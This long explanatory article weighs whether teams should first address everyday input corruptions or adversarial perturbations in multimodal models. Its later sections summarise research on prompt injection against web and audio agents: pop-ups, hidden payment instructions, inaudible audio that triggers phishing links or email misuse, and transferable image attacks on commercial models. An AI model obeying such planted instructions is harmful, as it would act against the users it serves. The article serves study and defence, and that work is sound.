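# Robustness of multimodal generative models to everyday input corruptions and to adversarial perturbations

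## What can go wrong with an input, and two meanings of robustness

A multimodal generative model takes in or produces more than one kind of data (text, images, sound) and generates its output rather than choosing from a fixed list of classes. People use such models to ask questions about a photograph, dictate a message or turn a typed description into a picture. The photograph may be dark, the recording noisy and the description full of typos. Sometimes people also alter an input on purpose to make the model fail. Robustness is the degree to which a model's output stays correct despite such changes.

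Researchers disagree about which input changes deserve attention first. Some would start with everyday corruptions, at least in deployed systems, and others with adversarial attacks. A third group treats the two as one problem, and a fourth doubts that the blur and noise used in lab tests resemble real use. They disagree partly because "robustness" refers to two different quantities, and a model can score well on one and badly on the other.

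### Models by what goes in and what comes out

| Model | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model | an image and text | text |
| Speech recogniser | recorded speech | a transcript |
| Audio-language model | speech or other sound, often with text | usually text |
| Text-to-image model | a written description | an image |
| Text-to-speech model | text | spoken audio |

Each kind of input can go wrong in different ways. *Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2024) lists 29 corruptions for images, 16 for speech and 23 for text. The text corruptions range from neighbouring-key typos and swapped letters to paraphrases of whole sentences, which hardly count as damage.

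A language model computes on numbers, so a multimodal model needs an encoder, the part that converts an image or recording into numbers. A typical image encoder divides the picture into small patches and produces a list of numbers for each. The language model then processes those lists together with the words of the question. If the encoder loses a detail, the language model can only guess at it.

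Audio-language models are built the same way, with an audio encoder connected to a language model. Speech recognisers have been moving towards this design, and Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, distinguish three generations. The oldest maps sound straight to characters and has no language model. The second includes OpenAI's Whisper, whose decoder learned the patterns of language from 680,000 hours of transcribed audio. The newest passes the encoder's output to a large language model that learned those patterns from written text. Knowing these patterns helps a recogniser fill a gap in a bad recording, but it also carries a risk. In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) observed that current recognisers often produce plausible words that nobody spoke when the sound is partial or degraded.

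### A photograph, from lens to model

Suppose a shopper photographs a price label in a dim shop and asks a vision-language model what the item costs. *R-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from scene to model into seven steps and names 33 corruptions that can occur along it.

The first problem is low light. A sensor in a dim room collects few photons, and their random arrival shows up as grain. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) traces sensor noise to several stages as the camera converts photons to electrons, then to voltage, then to digital numbers. A photographer can let in more light with a longer exposure or a wider aperture, but both can blur the image. A longer exposure gives the hand time to move (motion blur), and a wider aperture puts anything outside the focal distance out of focus (defocus blur).

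The phone's software then smooths away grain, sharpens edges and saves the picture as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail to save space. A poor connection can lose or repeat blocks of the image. Li and colleagues also count some repairs, including denoising and sharpening, as corruptions because each leaves its own traces.

Corruptions that look alike can have different origins. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) uses blur as an example. Defocus blur varies with depth, motion blur follows the movement, and smoothing by the camera's software is often uniform across the frame. A model that handles one may still fail on another, so the paper labels each corruption by both where it arises and how it looks.

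The last step, resizing, happens inside the system, where the user never sees it. Most ready-made image encoders work at low resolution, as *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) explains, so some systems cut a large photograph into tiles and add a shrunken copy of the whole. The number of tiles depends on the picture's dimensions, and a tiny change in size can alter it abruptly. In *Reading Right, Answering Wrong*, Lin, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that changing one picture's height by a single pixel switched the model MiniCPM-V-4.5 between four tiles and two, and changed its answer from 24, which was right, to 1.

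Lin and colleagues found the same effect across seven models and four sets of questions. One-pixel resizes that changed the tiling, or the grid of patches, switched answers between right and wrong more often than one-pixel resizes that did not, by 5.59 percentage points on average. The information often survived the resize: in 59.3% of 300 errors that they traced to the changed layout, the model could still transcribe the correct value once they told it what to read.

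### A spoken request, from mouth to model

Now suppose someone calls across a kitchen to a smart speaker. Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026), in *FFASR*, write the sound that the device records as a sum:

$$y(t) = (h_s * s)(t) + \sum_k (h_k * n_k)(t) + d(t)$$

Here s(t) is the clean speech at time t, each n_k is the sound of a noise source such as a fan or a second talker, and d(t) is the device's own hiss. The terms h_s and h_k describe the room. Each is the pattern of echoes that a single click at its source's position would produce at the microphone. The star stands for convolution, which replaces every instant of a sound with a scaled copy of the echo pattern and adds up the copies.

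Every part of the sum can do harm. Echo (reverberation) smears each speech sound into the ones that follow. Distance makes this worse, since the direct sound weakens while the reflections from the walls do not fall off nearly as much, and short consonants suffer most. Background noise covers the quiet consonants. The usual measure of noise is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which expresses in decibels how much stronger the speech is than the noise:

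$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\text{energy of the speech}}{\text{energy of the noise}}$$

Speech with ten times the energy of the noise has an SNR of 10 dB, and speech with the same energy as the noise has an SNR of 0 dB. Saini and colleagues compute SNR only over the moments when the person is speaking, so pauses do not distort it. In their test, they count 14 dB or more as high and −2 to 6 dB as low.

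A recording can also be damaged after the sound reaches the microphone. Tay and colleagues simulate clipping, which flattens the peaks of a voice too loud for the hardware, and two kinds of telephone coding, GSM for mobile calls and G.711 for landlines and internet calls. Both codings reduce the recording to 8,000 samples a second, too few to represent any frequency above 4 kHz. Most of the energy of consonants lies between 2 and 8 kHz, according to Saini and colleagues, so a telephone line removes much of what distinguishes an "s" from an "f". Software that detects the end of speech can also trigger too early and cut a request short.

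Word error rate (WER) is the number of wrong, missing and added words in the transcript, divided by the number of words actually spoken. If "call my sister at nine" is transcribed as "call my sister at five", one word in five is wrong, so the WER is 20%. Because added words count, the rate can exceed 100%. WER doesn't account for how serious each error is. Tay and colleagues give the example of a voice agent that must tell "delete" from "delete all", where a single added word could wipe out somebody's files.

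### Accident, attack and wider shift

Every change to an input on these two journeys is a common corruption, meaning that it arises in ordinary use and is not chosen with the model in mind. An adversarial perturbation is a small change that someone has chosen to make a particular model fail. Distribution shift is the broadest term and covers any difference between the inputs a model was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. These categories are hard to separate. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, study changes that happen "by chance and/or accident" and concede that these cannot be completely separated from distribution shift. Three awkward cases show how well the definitions work and where they are difficult to apply.

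In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white rectangular stickers on a real stop sign. The stickers made an image classifier mistake it for another sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. The researchers modelled the pattern on graffiti so that passers-by would not find it suspicious.

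Adversarial stickers differ from accidental ones in how their pattern was chosen, which can't be determined by inspecting the sign. Eykholt and colleagues computed their pattern by repeatedly checking it against the classifier, over many distances and viewing angles, until it reliably caused the error they wanted. A child with a sheet of stickers does no such search, and neither does a vandal who hopes to confuse cars but knows nothing about their software. The vandal's pattern is statistically closer to the child's than to the computed one, even though the vandal has an attacker's motive.

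Tailoring an attack also limits where it works. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports how published attacks performed against commercial sign-reading systems. Some worked every time against certain functions, but they did not generalize well, and overall success was much lower than academic results had suggested.

Flipping an image upside down rearranges its pixels without destroying any, and it requires no knowledge of the model. A flip has no severity (the strength at which a test applies a corruption), because an image is either flipped or not. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) includes it among the on/off changes in its test of vision-language models. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, flipping did more harm than 39 of 42 other corruptions at their highest severity.

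Whether a vertical flip counts as a common corruption depends on how often it occurs. A page scanned upside down comes out rotated, but a vertical flip also mirrors the writing, which is presumably much rarer. A flip can also change the correct answer to a question, such as what is at the top of the picture, whereas blur does not. Any test that reuses the original answer key assumes that the corruption doesn't change the answers.

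A **regional accent** is a property of the speaker, and the recording may be perfect. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) therefore classes accented speech as speech variation, separate from noise, and selects clean recordings of it. Tay and colleagues also distinguish who is speaking from where. Recognisers still make more errors on some accents than on others. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets, after excluding collections with too many noisy recordings. The average gap in WER between a standard accent and the worst-recognised one ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points.

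Metzger and colleagues look for the cause in how developers build and test recognisers. Of 61 evaluations in the technical reports for these systems, only 12 considered accent diversity at all. That makes accent a case of distribution shift. Noise reduction will not help, because there is no noise to remove. A tester also cannot compare a clean input with its corrupted version, as with blur or echo, because accented speech has no clean original.

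### Average case and worst case

The two meanings of robustness go back, in the form most corruption research uses, to Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They define corruption robustness as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y) \sim D}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\right]$$

In this formula, x is an image, y is its correct label, and D is the distribution these pairs come from. The model is f, and f(x) is its output for x. C is a set of corruptions, c is one of them, and c(x) is the image after that corruption. The probability ℙ that the model is right about a corrupted image is its accuracy under c. The expectation 𝔼 averages that accuracy over all the corruptions, weighting each by how often it occurs in the real world.

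Corruption robustness depends heavily on the weights. Suppose a model is right on 90% of compressed images and 50% of motion-blurred ones. If 95% of the images it receives are compressed and 5% are blurred, its corruption robustness is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 50%, or 88%. With equal weights, it would be 70%.

Adversarial robustness replaces the average with a minimum:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} \mathbb{P}_{(x,y) \sim D}\big(f(x+\delta) = y\big)$$

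Here δ is a change added to the pixels, ‖δ‖ₚ is its size, and b is the budget, a small limit on that size. The value of p determines how size is measured. With p = ∞ it is the largest change to any single pixel value, and with p = 2 it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The result is the accuracy that remains after the most harmful change the budget allows.

The formula as written uses the same δ for all images, because the minimum is outside the probability. Many attacks instead compute a new δ for each input. Robustness to these attacks is the share of inputs that the model gets right under every permitted δ, which is equal to or lower than the formula's value. Both kinds of attack also exist for speech, and Shah and colleagues test recognisers against each.

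Neither quantity determines the other. The model that scored 88% could have an adversarial robustness near zero if almost every image has a damaging δ that ordinary use almost never produces. A high adversarial score doesn't guarantee robustness to everyday corruptions either, since fog or heavy blur alters an image far more than a small budget b permits. Eykholt and colleagues' stickers also fit the formula poorly. They are plainly visible, but they escape suspicion because people expect graffiti.

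Both definitions assume a classifier, whose output either equals y or does not. A generative model writes sentences, so researchers have to adapt the definitions. Saxena and colleagues give the model multiple-choice questions and extract the chosen option from its reply. For speech recognisers, researchers use word error rate (WER) instead of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues measure self-consistency, which is how closely the output for a corrupted input matches either the clean input or the output for the clean input. This measure requires no answer key, but a model that makes the same mistake on the clean and corrupted inputs can score well.

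To measure corruption robustness, Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying corruptions to the validation images of ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They used 15 types of corruption: three of noise, four of blur, four of weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four they call digital (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each type has five levels of severity, which makes 75 corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich intend the images only for testing and discourage training on the same corruptions, because they want to measure how a model handles corruptions that were not in its training data. Later tests of vision-language models mostly follow this pattern.

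The ImageNet-C summary score leaves out one part of the definition, which is how often each corruption occurs in practice. It gives all 15 types equal weight, so frost on the lens counts as much as JPEG compression.

When Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote, many papers on image models used "robustness" to mean only adversarial robustness. They remarked that speech research instead paid more attention to street noise, chatter and wind than to adversarial audio, because these noises were always present and still an unsolved problem. Five years later, Shah and colleagues found that existing speech benchmarks still largely overlooked adversarial attacks, and they included some in their own benchmark.

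## The case for putting common corruptions first

A team that runs a multimodal model has a limited budget for testing it and making it more robust. Some people think the team should deal with common corruptions before spending anything on adversarial perturbations. They argue that corruptions reach every deployed system without anyone intending harm, and that ordinary changes to an input already cause large failures. An attacker needs a motive, access and skill to craft a perturbation, and real attackers usually have easier methods. Supporters of this view add that a team can list corruptions, measure their effect and budget for them.

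Most of the evidence about attackers comes from spam filters, malware detectors and image classifiers, which people have been trying to evade for years. Someone who attacks such a system wants it to produce a wrong label. Attackers have more possible goals with generative models, so the evidence applies to them only partly.

### Corruptions need no attacker

Dim rooms, shaky hands and poor connections degrade a model's inputs whether or not anyone attacks it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with self-driving cars, which have to handle stop signs blown over by the wind, junctions with missing signs, and pedestrians wearing shirts with road signs printed on them.

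Corruptions can reach every system, but we can't infer from this how often they do. Saxena and colleagues, for example, describe sensor noise, bad weather, compression and blur as common in real use, but they did not count them in any service's traffic. The mix must also differ between services. A tool that reads screenshots will rarely receive images with motion blur, whereas an app for mechanics may receive them often.

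Each operator can sample past requests to find out what share arrived blurred or noisy. Past traffic is a better guide to future corruptions than to future attacks, because attackers who find a weakness tend to come back, whereas a model's weakness to blur won't make blur more frequent.

### Mild changes, large losses

Frequent corruptions matter only if they do harm, and they can do harm without anyone searching for a model's weak points. Saxena and colleagues found that mild glass blur, which scrambles nearby pixels much as frosted glass would, lowered nine vision-language models' MMBench scores by an average of 8.1 percentage points. In tests by Lin and colleagues, one-pixel resizes changed some right answers to wrong ones without visibly damaging the image. Gilmer and colleagues cite an experiment in which moving one object around in the background sometimes made a detector miss or mislabel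 other objects.

A sceptic could object that these are the worst of the many corruptions tested. On MMBench, roughly 65% to 90% of the mild corruptions, depending on the model, lowered the score by one point or less. Glass blur is also a poor example of everyday damage, since few people take photos through frosted glass.

This refutes the broad claim that models do badly on degraded inputs in general, but some mild changes still do a lot of harm, and a team can't tell which ones without testing. Small drops in accuracy also add up. If accuracy falls by one percentage point on 5% of 10 million daily requests, the service makes 5,000 more errors a day.

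### Motive, access and skill

The most efficient attacks compute gradients, which show how a model's error changes as each pixel changes. This requires white-box access, meaning a copy of the model's internals. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see the answers.

Gilmer and colleagues reviewed papers proposing defences against such attacks. In well over fifty of them, the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only within a small budget, like b in the formula for adversarial robustness. The researchers looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need the changed image to be indistinguishable from the original to a human, but found none.

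Real attackers have more freedom than those rules allow. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can try to get past a copyright filter by cropping the video or filming a television screen, since viewers will put up with either. A spammer can compose an image from scratch. Knocking over the stop sign works in any light and doesn't require the effort and machine learning expertise needed to compute stickers like those of Eykholt and colleagues.

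These examples suggest that a tiny pixel change is a poor model of what attackers do, although attacks such as piracy and spam are common.

For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. A security company also gave them data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fake websites. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages. The vast majority differed from everything in its training data. The researchers found decades-old evasion tricks in a small subset of the rest.

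They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries, and the third-place team used 608 but submitted its solution first. Both relied only on what they knew about phishing. If contestants trying to save queries can succeed without an attack algorithm, criminals probably can too.

This evidence has gaps. The company supplied pages its detector was uncertain about, so a page that fooled the detector completely would not be among them. The incident database contains only incidents that somebody noticed and reported. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". Their data also end in 2022, before AI agents that can write and run attack code were widely available, so the claim about skill is the most likely to be out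 of date.

More recent work mostly supports their view. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, examined eight cases that others had presented as real-world or practical attacks. In one, criminals defrauded a Chinese government tax office of $77 million by passing its facial recognition check with stolen photographs and deepfakes. Raff and colleagues argue that fingerprints or in-person registration would have prevented much of the loss. They also argue that an attacker who wants to change a cancer diagnosis would need far less effort to change the patient's record than to alter the scan so that a model misreads it.

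One of the eight cases fits the argument badly. The antivirus product Cylance used a list of trusted files to avoid false alarms. Anyone could reverse-engineer the list from the product and insert strings from it into malware, which the detector then classified as harmless. Raff and colleagues concede that a more robust model was one of the few workable remedies, because home users could study the product on their own machines for as long as they liked.

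*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detectors, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues on the lack of evidence that any real intruder has used gradients.

### What practitioners report

Surveys of people who build these systems point the same way, though they are better evidence of how worried people are than of how often attacks happen. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations and found that most lacked the means to protect their models, detect attacks or respond to them. Raff and colleagues report that only six of the organisations were ready to assign staff to building robust models.

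*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners. Some had experienced evasion, in which an attacker alters an input, or poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. The practitioners still seemed more concerned about privacy, failures not caused by an attacker, and ordinary security problems such as access control and botnets.

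But low concern may reflect low awareness. Grosse and colleagues found that practitioners who knew more about attacks on machine learning were more worried about them. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* and found that concern was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning, though the sample is too small to establish much. Kumar and colleagues' result also weakens the argument, because organisations that can't detect attacks can't report them.

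### Attackers without gradients

An attacker may do damage without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes how an attacker could make random changes, keep the one that helps most and repeat. Gilmer and colleagues attacked what was then the best-defended classifier of handwritten digits by simply drawing a line across each digit at a random angle. They needed a median of six attempts to cause an error. Planting instructions in an image or a recording may require even less skill.

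Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagreed with his colleagues about how to count such errors. He thought that in security, how often a model fails on ordinary test data matters less than whether an attacker can find an error easily, repeat it at will and use it against many models. An error that almost never occurs by chance can meet all three conditions.

Supporters of the corruptions-first view reply that a random line across a digit is much like a common corruption, so testing for corruptions covers some of what an unskilled attacker would try. Gilmer and colleagues also call robustness to such simple changes a necessary step towards robustness to a skilled attacker who can make the same kinds of change.

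The other reply is that an operator can stop attackers without changing the model. It can require users to register, limit how many queries they send, or retrain regularly so that old attacks stop working. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers, the first of which block attacks at scale. The system also delays its decisions, so attackers don't get quick feedback. Registration and query limits don't help a model handle a blurred photograph, which is a good reason to spend money on corruptions if the budget for improving the model itself is short.

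The second reply is weaker where attackers have a copy of the model or much to gain. Raff and colleagues recommend that governments, banks and companies whose models are built into other firms' products make robustness to attack a primary concern. They consider black-box evasion a realistic threat to businesses generally. They also expect crafted attacks to eventually become the cheapest route if companies improve only their ordinary security. The claim that attackers have easier methods therefore holds best for a typical company today, and for tiny perturbations in particular.

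### Lists, measurements and budgets

Saxena and colleagues' benchmark has 133 settings, made up of 42 corruptions at three levels of severity and seven on/off changes. It measures the drop in accuracy for each setting, and using more test images makes that measurement more precise. A team can run all the settings on its own model, fix the worst failures and run them again after each update.

A test against attacks is harder to interpret. Finding the most damaging permitted change is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time, and testers use an approximate search instead. If the search finds no damaging change, the model may be robust or the search may have been poor, so the reported score can be too high but not too low. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later researchers showed to be weaker than claimed. They consider tests on kinds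 of change absent from the model's training more reliable, though still limited.

A risk isn't important just because it is easy to measure. The 133 settings cover only what someone thought of and could program. Like the ImageNet-C score, they also leave out how often each corruption occurs, which anyone setting a budget needs to know.

An audit can supply some of the missing information. Raff and colleagues advise companies to pick predictions at random and have people check them carefully, which sets an upper limit on the share that could be attacks. The same audit would show how many inputs were blurred, noisy, or damaged in ways that no benchmark lists.

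A team can measure the share of its inputs that are corrupted, but its estimate of the attack rate is largely a guess. Suppose the auditors check 10,000 requests and find 500 blurred ones and no attacks. They can be 95% confident that the true share of blurred requests is within about 0.4 percentage points of 5%. For attacks, the usual rule of thumb divides three by the sample size, so they can be 95% confident only that attacks make up less than about 0.03% of requests. Lowering that limit to 0.001% would take about 300,000 checks without finding an attack. Both limits assume that the auditors can recognise changes designed to escape notice.

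### An expected-loss example

Expected loss is the number of errors multiplied by the harm each one causes. The rates in this example are invented, except for the 8.1-point drop, which was measured for mild glass blur and is used here for all blur.

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, and 5% of them, or 500,000, arrive blurred. Accuracy on those requests falls by 8.1 points, which produces 40,500 extra errors. Attackers send 0.001% of the requests, or 100, and succeed 90% of the time, which produces 90 errors. Blur therefore causes 450 times as many errors as attacks do, so attacks do more damage overall only if each error they cause is more than 450 times as harmful as one caused by blur.

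In general, attacks cause the greater loss when

$$\frac{c_a}{c_n} > \frac{q\,\Delta}{p\,s}$$

Here c_a is the cost of an error caused by an attack, and c_n is the cost of an ordinary error. The share of blurred requests is q, and Δ is the accuracy drop on them. The share of attacked requests is p, and s is the attackers' success rate. The total number of requests cancels out. The table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

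| Assumption changed | Extra errors from blur | Errors from attacks | Cost ratio above which attacks matter more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40,500 | 90 | 450 |
| Blur costs 1 point, not 8.1 | 5,000 | 90 | about 56 |
| 0.5% of requests are blurred, not 5% | 4,050 | 90 | 45 |
| Attacks succeed 33% of the time, not 90% | 40,500 | 33 | about 1,227 |
| 0.03% of requests are attacks, not 0.001% | 40,500 | 2,700 | 15 |
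| 0.45% of requests are attacks | 40,500 | 40,500 | 1 |
| Blur costs 1 point and 0.03% are attacks | 5,000 | 2,700 | about 1.9 |

The 33% success rate is the upper end of what Raff and colleagues report for attackers who know only part of how a system works. The 0.03% attack rate is the upper bound from the audit of 10,000 requests. Combining that rate with a one-point drop lowers the threshold from 450 to less than 2. A company that has checked 10,000 requests and found no attacks therefore can't conclude from this calculation alone that corruptions are the greater risk.

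The cost ratio varies at least as much. Raff and colleagues compare two loans that a model should have refused. An ordinary borrower may repay the money, or a court may force repayment, but a criminal may already have moved it to a country that won't cooperate. They think the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, so a ratio of 450 is conceivable for a bank, though hard to imagine for an app that reads price labels. Attackers will also tend to pick the requests where an error is worth most to them.

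The formula's weakest point is that it treats p as fixed, when attackers have reason to repeat an attack that benefits them. If attacks rose from 100 to 45,000 a day, they would cause as many errors as blur.

### What a defence costs

A larger expected loss is a reason to act only if there is a remedy worth its price. Raff and colleagues compare an ordinary model with one made robust to attack. The ordinary model has accuracy A, and the robust one has accuracy A − z, because such models usually lose some accuracy on normal inputs. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model is wrong about attacked inputs no more often than about any others. Leaving out the cost of training, the two models do equally well when

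$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a p = (1-A+z)\big[c_n(1-p) + c_a p\big]$$

If all errors are equally harmful, this simplifies to z = Ap. With 95% accuracy and attacks on 1% of requests, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 points, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate. At the example's attack rate of 0.001%, the limit is less than a thousandth of a point. Even if each attack error were 450 times as harmful as an ordinary one, the limit would be only about 0.43 points.

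Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of real image classifiers that leads to the same conclusion. One defended model was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Another defended model was not the best choice at any attack rate.

These calculations cover only one remedy, a model that gives up accuracy for robustness. Limiting queries doesn't reduce accuracy, so it may be worthwhile even when attacks are much rarer. Making a model robust to blur also has drawbacks, which a full comparison would have to include.

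### Separate duties under the EU AI Act

European law separates the two risks without ranking them. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. One paragraph requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies that arise within the system or in its surroundings, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. Blurred photographs and noisy rooms fit most naturally under that paragraph, although the article mentions neither.

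The next paragraph covers attempts by outsiders to change a system's use, output or performance by exploiting its weaknesses, including through adversarial examples and poisoning. Measures against these attacks must suit the circumstances and the risks, which leaves room for the cost comparison that Raff and colleagues propose. A provider can't satisfy one paragraph by pointing to its work on the other. The article therefore supports testing for corruptions separately, but not postponing work on attacks until that testing is complete.

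Article 15 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it along with the other requirements for high-risk systems. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Delays in preparing technical standards were one reason for the postponement, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear. High-risk systems already in use by those dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

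## The case for putting adversarial perturbations first

People who would deal with attacks first object that the expected-loss example treats attacks as if they arrived at a steady rate, like blurred photographs. An attacker studies the system, tries again after each failure and chooses the error that benefits them most. Accuracy on ordinary inputs is therefore a poor guide to how the system will perform under attack.

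Much of the recent evidence for putting adversarial perturbations first concerns models that read web pages, look at screenshots or listen to recordings for a user. Some of the attacks are adversarial perturbations in the strict sense. Others are what security researchers call prompt injection, in which someone plants an instruction in material the model will process, hoping the model will follow it.

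### Searching for the worst case

Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is "effectively worthless", because an attacker needs only one that works. By contrast, a filter that removed 99% of the errors caused by blur would be excellent. If each attack independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, attempts are rarely independent. A good filter may block every version of the same trick, but attackers also learn from their failures.

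Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, measured how much that learning helps. They studied web agents, which browse on a user's behalf by looking at a screenshot and choosing where to click or type. The researchers put pop-ups on copies of ten websites. Each looked like an ordinary message, such as a request to sign in again, but its button led to a mock attacker's page or download.

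Fixed pop-ups led one undefended agent to complete the harmful action in 89.3% of runs. SnapGuard, a detector that inspects screenshots, cut that rate to 15.9%. The rate rose to 80.6% when the attacker could try up to ten versions of each pop-up and see how the detector responded, even without access to the detector's weights. A company that tested only fixed pop-ups would have thought that SnapGuard stopped more than four in five attacks.

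Adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time across the 21 combinations of agent and defence. That average overstates what the search achieved, because most of the defences had barely hindered the fixed pop-ups. Searching made a large difference only where a defence had worked against the fixed pop-ups.

### An attack rate that follows profit

Google expects attackers to consider whether an attack is worthwhile, as they do with other crimes. Its security researchers write that planted instructions used to be difficult to exploit, partly because a hijacked AI system often failed to carry out the malicious action. More capable systems are more valuable targets, and attackers have begun to automate their work with AI. The researchers searched Common Crawl, a monthly archive of two to three billion public web pages, and found that malicious planted instructions increased by 32% between November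 2025 and February 2026.

Some of these attempts already seek payments. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that the security company Forcepoint found a page containing a complete PayPal transaction, written for AI agents that can make payments. Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) reports that another security company, Zscaler, found sites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that criminals are also developing tools for such attacks.

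Planted instructions are still rare on the web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 Common Crawl and confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages. That is about eight per million, which happens to be close to the 0.001% invented for the expected-loss example. Many of the instructions were not hostile, since some site owners only wanted to protect their content or identify bots. The researchers also tested such pages on 13 models, which followed the instructions in at most 8% of trials.

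In the expected-loss example, attacks would have to increase 450-fold to cause as many errors as blur. If they grew by 32% every three months, that would take about five and a half years. Two measurements can't establish a trend, but the argument depends on attacks spreading much faster than Google measured, perhaps because someone finds one that reliably makes money.

### Choosing the error

An attacker can choose which error to cause, whereas most errors caused by blur benefit nobody. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nearly inaudible changes to recordings on 13 audio-language models. Depending on the recording, the changes could make a model refuse the user's request, state a falsehood, pass on a phishing link or misuse a tool such as email. Average success rates for these kinds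 of misbehaviour ranged from 79% to 96%.

Adversarial perturbations can also harm the provider. *LingoLoop Attack* (2025) describes altered images that make a model produce long, costly answers. These images made GPT-4o produce 22.7% more words than an earlier attack of this kind did.

In *AnchorPrompt*, Mousavi, Ivry and colleagues (2026) directly compared the effects of accidental and deliberate changes to audio. They asked audio-language models multiple-choice questions about recordings, such as which animal was making a sound. In one test, they added noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 or 0 dB. In another, they added a synthetic voice, no louder than the recording, that spoke one of the wrong answers. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy fell from 65.9% to 58.8% with the noise and to 29.5% with the voice. The accuracy of two other models fell by 4 and 7 percentage points with the noise, and by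 33 and 46 with the voice.

Anyone could hear that voice, and a television in the background might have a similar effect, though its audio would rarely happen to include one of the wrong answers.

### One perturbation, many targets

An attacker may be able to reuse one perturbation on many images, whereas an accidental blur affects a single photograph. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) tested perturbations designed to make a model describe any picture as showing a subject of the attacker's choice. The researchers computed each perturbation from 20 images and then added it to 30 new ones. The perturbations worked on the new images 61.7% of the time with GPT-4o, 56.7% with Gemini 2.0 and 15.9% with Claude. An older method, not designed for reuse, succeeded against GPT-4o on 93.0% of the images it had been computed from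 but only 3.3% of new ones.

How well an adversarial image transfers from one model to another depends on how closely the models are related. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attacker alters one image on a page, such as a product photo, to make a web agent click on that product. Images computed on one model worked 81.2% to 93.5% of the time on closely related models, but only 4.5% to 23.8% of the time on models from other families. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) reached a similar conclusion after testing more than 40 models with images meant to disable their safety training.

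Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) got a very different result more recently in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They computed perturbations on five open models and tested them in August 2026 on five commercial ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The perturbations succeeded 66.7% of the time on average, and more than half the time on each of the five commercial models.

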